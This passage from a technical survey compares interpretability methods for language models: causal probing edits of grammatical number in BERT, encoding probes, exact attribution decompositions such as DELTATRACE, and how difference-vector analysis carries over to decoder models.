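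Replacing a property's value seems to work better than erasing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues edited BERT's state for the masked verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". Before the edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time. They used separate probes to measure how completely each edit changed the subject's number and how well it preserved the number of the nearest noun. In the last layer, a linear edit that switched the subject's number scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. INLP, which tries to erase number, scored 0.33 and 0.78. At most edit strengths, the switching edit reversed nearly all of BERT's choices.

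Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does poorly because every English noun is either singular or plural, so the edited state corresponds to no possible sentence. That favors adding a plural-minus-singular vector, since its effect corresponds to a real change, replacing "key" with "keys".

Their linear edits were the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, and nonlinear ones were better in lower layers. Adding a difference vector is a linear edit, so the upper layers look promising, but interactions with context are probably larger there too. It makes sense to test every layer, and probe accuracy is a poor guide to which will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe along one direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but the effect of edits along that direction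 peaked by far most clearly at layer 5. In BAGEL, another model, a probe succeeded in certain layers but edits along a single direction had no effect.

### From use to representation

If the edits work, BERT uses something that correlates with grammatical number. Whether this counts as representing number depends partly on what "represent" means. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a very permissive sense in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. For example, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. In this sense, a successful probe is enough to show that BERT represents number.

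Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a stricter standard. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. Behavior is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman considers these conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

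For number, the robustness condition requires testing hard cases. "News" ends in "s" but takes "is", while "police" has no plural ending but takes "are". In "the boy with the keys", the verb has to agree with "boy" although "keys" is closer. If a direction computed from ordinary nouns places "news" with the singulars, and editing it changes subject-verb agreement in all these constructions, it corresponds well to what people mean by number. If it fails on "news", it may encode the ending instead. A direction could pass in English and still have little to do with number in a language where verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the conclusion should name the constructions tested.

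### Separating correlated properties

Editing is hard to interpret when properties occur together. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this in *Beyond Decodability* with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction of probing by using linear regression to predict hidden states from known properties of the input.

They measure the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained, then remove one group of features, refit the regression, and see how much this share rises. The rise is what the group contributes beyond all the others. Because different groups can carry some of the same information, they also remove two groups together.

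The BERT-base analysis used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. One group of features was a context-free vector for each word, and another described the word's syntax. Removing either group raised the unexplained variance, though removing the word vectors raised it more. BERT's syntactic information is therefore not just a by-product of word identity. However, the syntactic group included the word's position and the sentence length, so some of its contribution may have little to do with grammar.

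An ordinary probe can easily extract information that makes up only a tiny part of the vector, so its results can differ sharply from the encoding probe's. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, for example, an ordinary probe could still recognize speech sounds from the top layers, but features describing those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the hidden states.

This method would suit difference vectors well. One could predict them from the target word's grammatical number, frequency and meaning, together with features of the context. If removing the context features raised the error on new sentences, the difference vectors would still contain some information about the context. Squared error is better than the unexplained share of variance for comparing difference vectors with raw states, because the subtraction also changes the total variance.

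A linear regression won't capture interactions unless it includes features for combinations of word and context. A feature group's contribution also depends on how many features it has and how detailed they are. Shen and colleagues stress that the encoding probe only observes the hidden states, so it can't show whether the encoder uses a property.

### Exact shares for each word

Other methods start from the input words instead of their properties and divide a result exactly among them. Oh and Schuler's decomposition does this for a hidden state from a single run. It can also estimate a word's effect without rerunning the model, by subtracting the word's share from the next-word scores and converting the remainder into probabilities.

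They used this to study which earlier words matter most in OPT, a left-to-right language model. The most important factor was how strongly two words tend to occur together, followed by whether they are grammatically linked and whether they refer to the same thing.

Subtracting a word's share gives a different result from masking the word. In the earlier single-head attention example, the target word's share was (1, 1) out of an output of (1.25, 1.25). Subtracting it leaves (0.25, 0.25), but the masked run gives (0.333, 0.333) because masking also shifts the attention weights.

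Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, instead divide the change between an original and a masked run. Their method measures how much masking a set of words lowers the log-probability of a fixed response, then traces this change backward through the network. In attention, both the weights P and the values V can change, and the method splits the output change as

ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

where Δ is the original minus the masked run and the bars mark averages of the two. In the example head, the change in value contributes (0.833, 0.833) and the changes in weight contribute (0.083, 0.083), which add up to the full difference of (0.917, 0.917).

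The method assigns all of this to the target word, the only input that changed. So for one masked word, it returns the total effect that the subtraction already gives. It becomes useful when several words are masked together and the total effect has to be divided among them. Even then, it returns one number per word for a chosen output, so dividing a difference vector of 768 coordinates would take 768 backward passes.

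Both methods are exact in that their shares add up to the total. But they give the same word different shares, (1, 1) and (0.917, 0.917), because only Oh and Schuler's method holds the attention weights fixed.

### Decoders and newer encoders

Most large language models are decoders, which process text from left to right. The algebra of the subtraction still holds, but masking a word can't affect any earlier position. A token at the start of the text, like [CLS], would therefore always have a difference of zero, so the obvious replacement is the final position. The mean over all positions becomes biased toward early words, because in a text of 20 tokens the first word can change all 20 states and the last word can change only one.

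The baseline is a bigger problem, because most decoders have no trained mask token. Liang and colleagues substitute the end-of-text token, which may carry a meaning of its own in the middle of a sentence. A decoder's state is also trained to predict the next word. So, unlike the mask token's state in BERT, the placeholder's state isn't a prediction of the missing word, and subtracting it may leave more of that word's predictable meaning in the difference.

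The closest equivalent to BERT's masked state is the state of the preceding token, which predicts the missing word. Cao and colleagues used this state for LLaMA. But it comes from a different position and a different word, so subtracting it no longer cancels out the effect of position, and the difference also contains the preceding word's features.

Tests of whether a model uses a property carry over to decoders more easily. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of seven decoders. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The other six models also did much worse. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) edited Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M to switch a property's value. Its own method changed the targeted property completely in its main tests. Similar edits with difference vectors should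 be possible in decoders if the baseline is adequate.

Newer encoders such as ModernBERT suit this method better, since they are trained with mask tokens and attend in both directions. The BERT measurements still need to be repeated on them, because the size of interactions, the best layers and the dominant coordinates depend on the model.

One common change in design may even make the vectors easier to analyze. BERT normalizes the running sum after every step, which rescales everything the vector already contains. Many newer models, including the decoders that Oh and Schuler studied, normalize only the input to each step and leave the running sum alone. At the target word's position, the difference before any final normalization is then exactly

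(word vector − mask vector) + the sum of the changes in each layer's output

One can therefore subtract the fixed first term and study only what the layers added.
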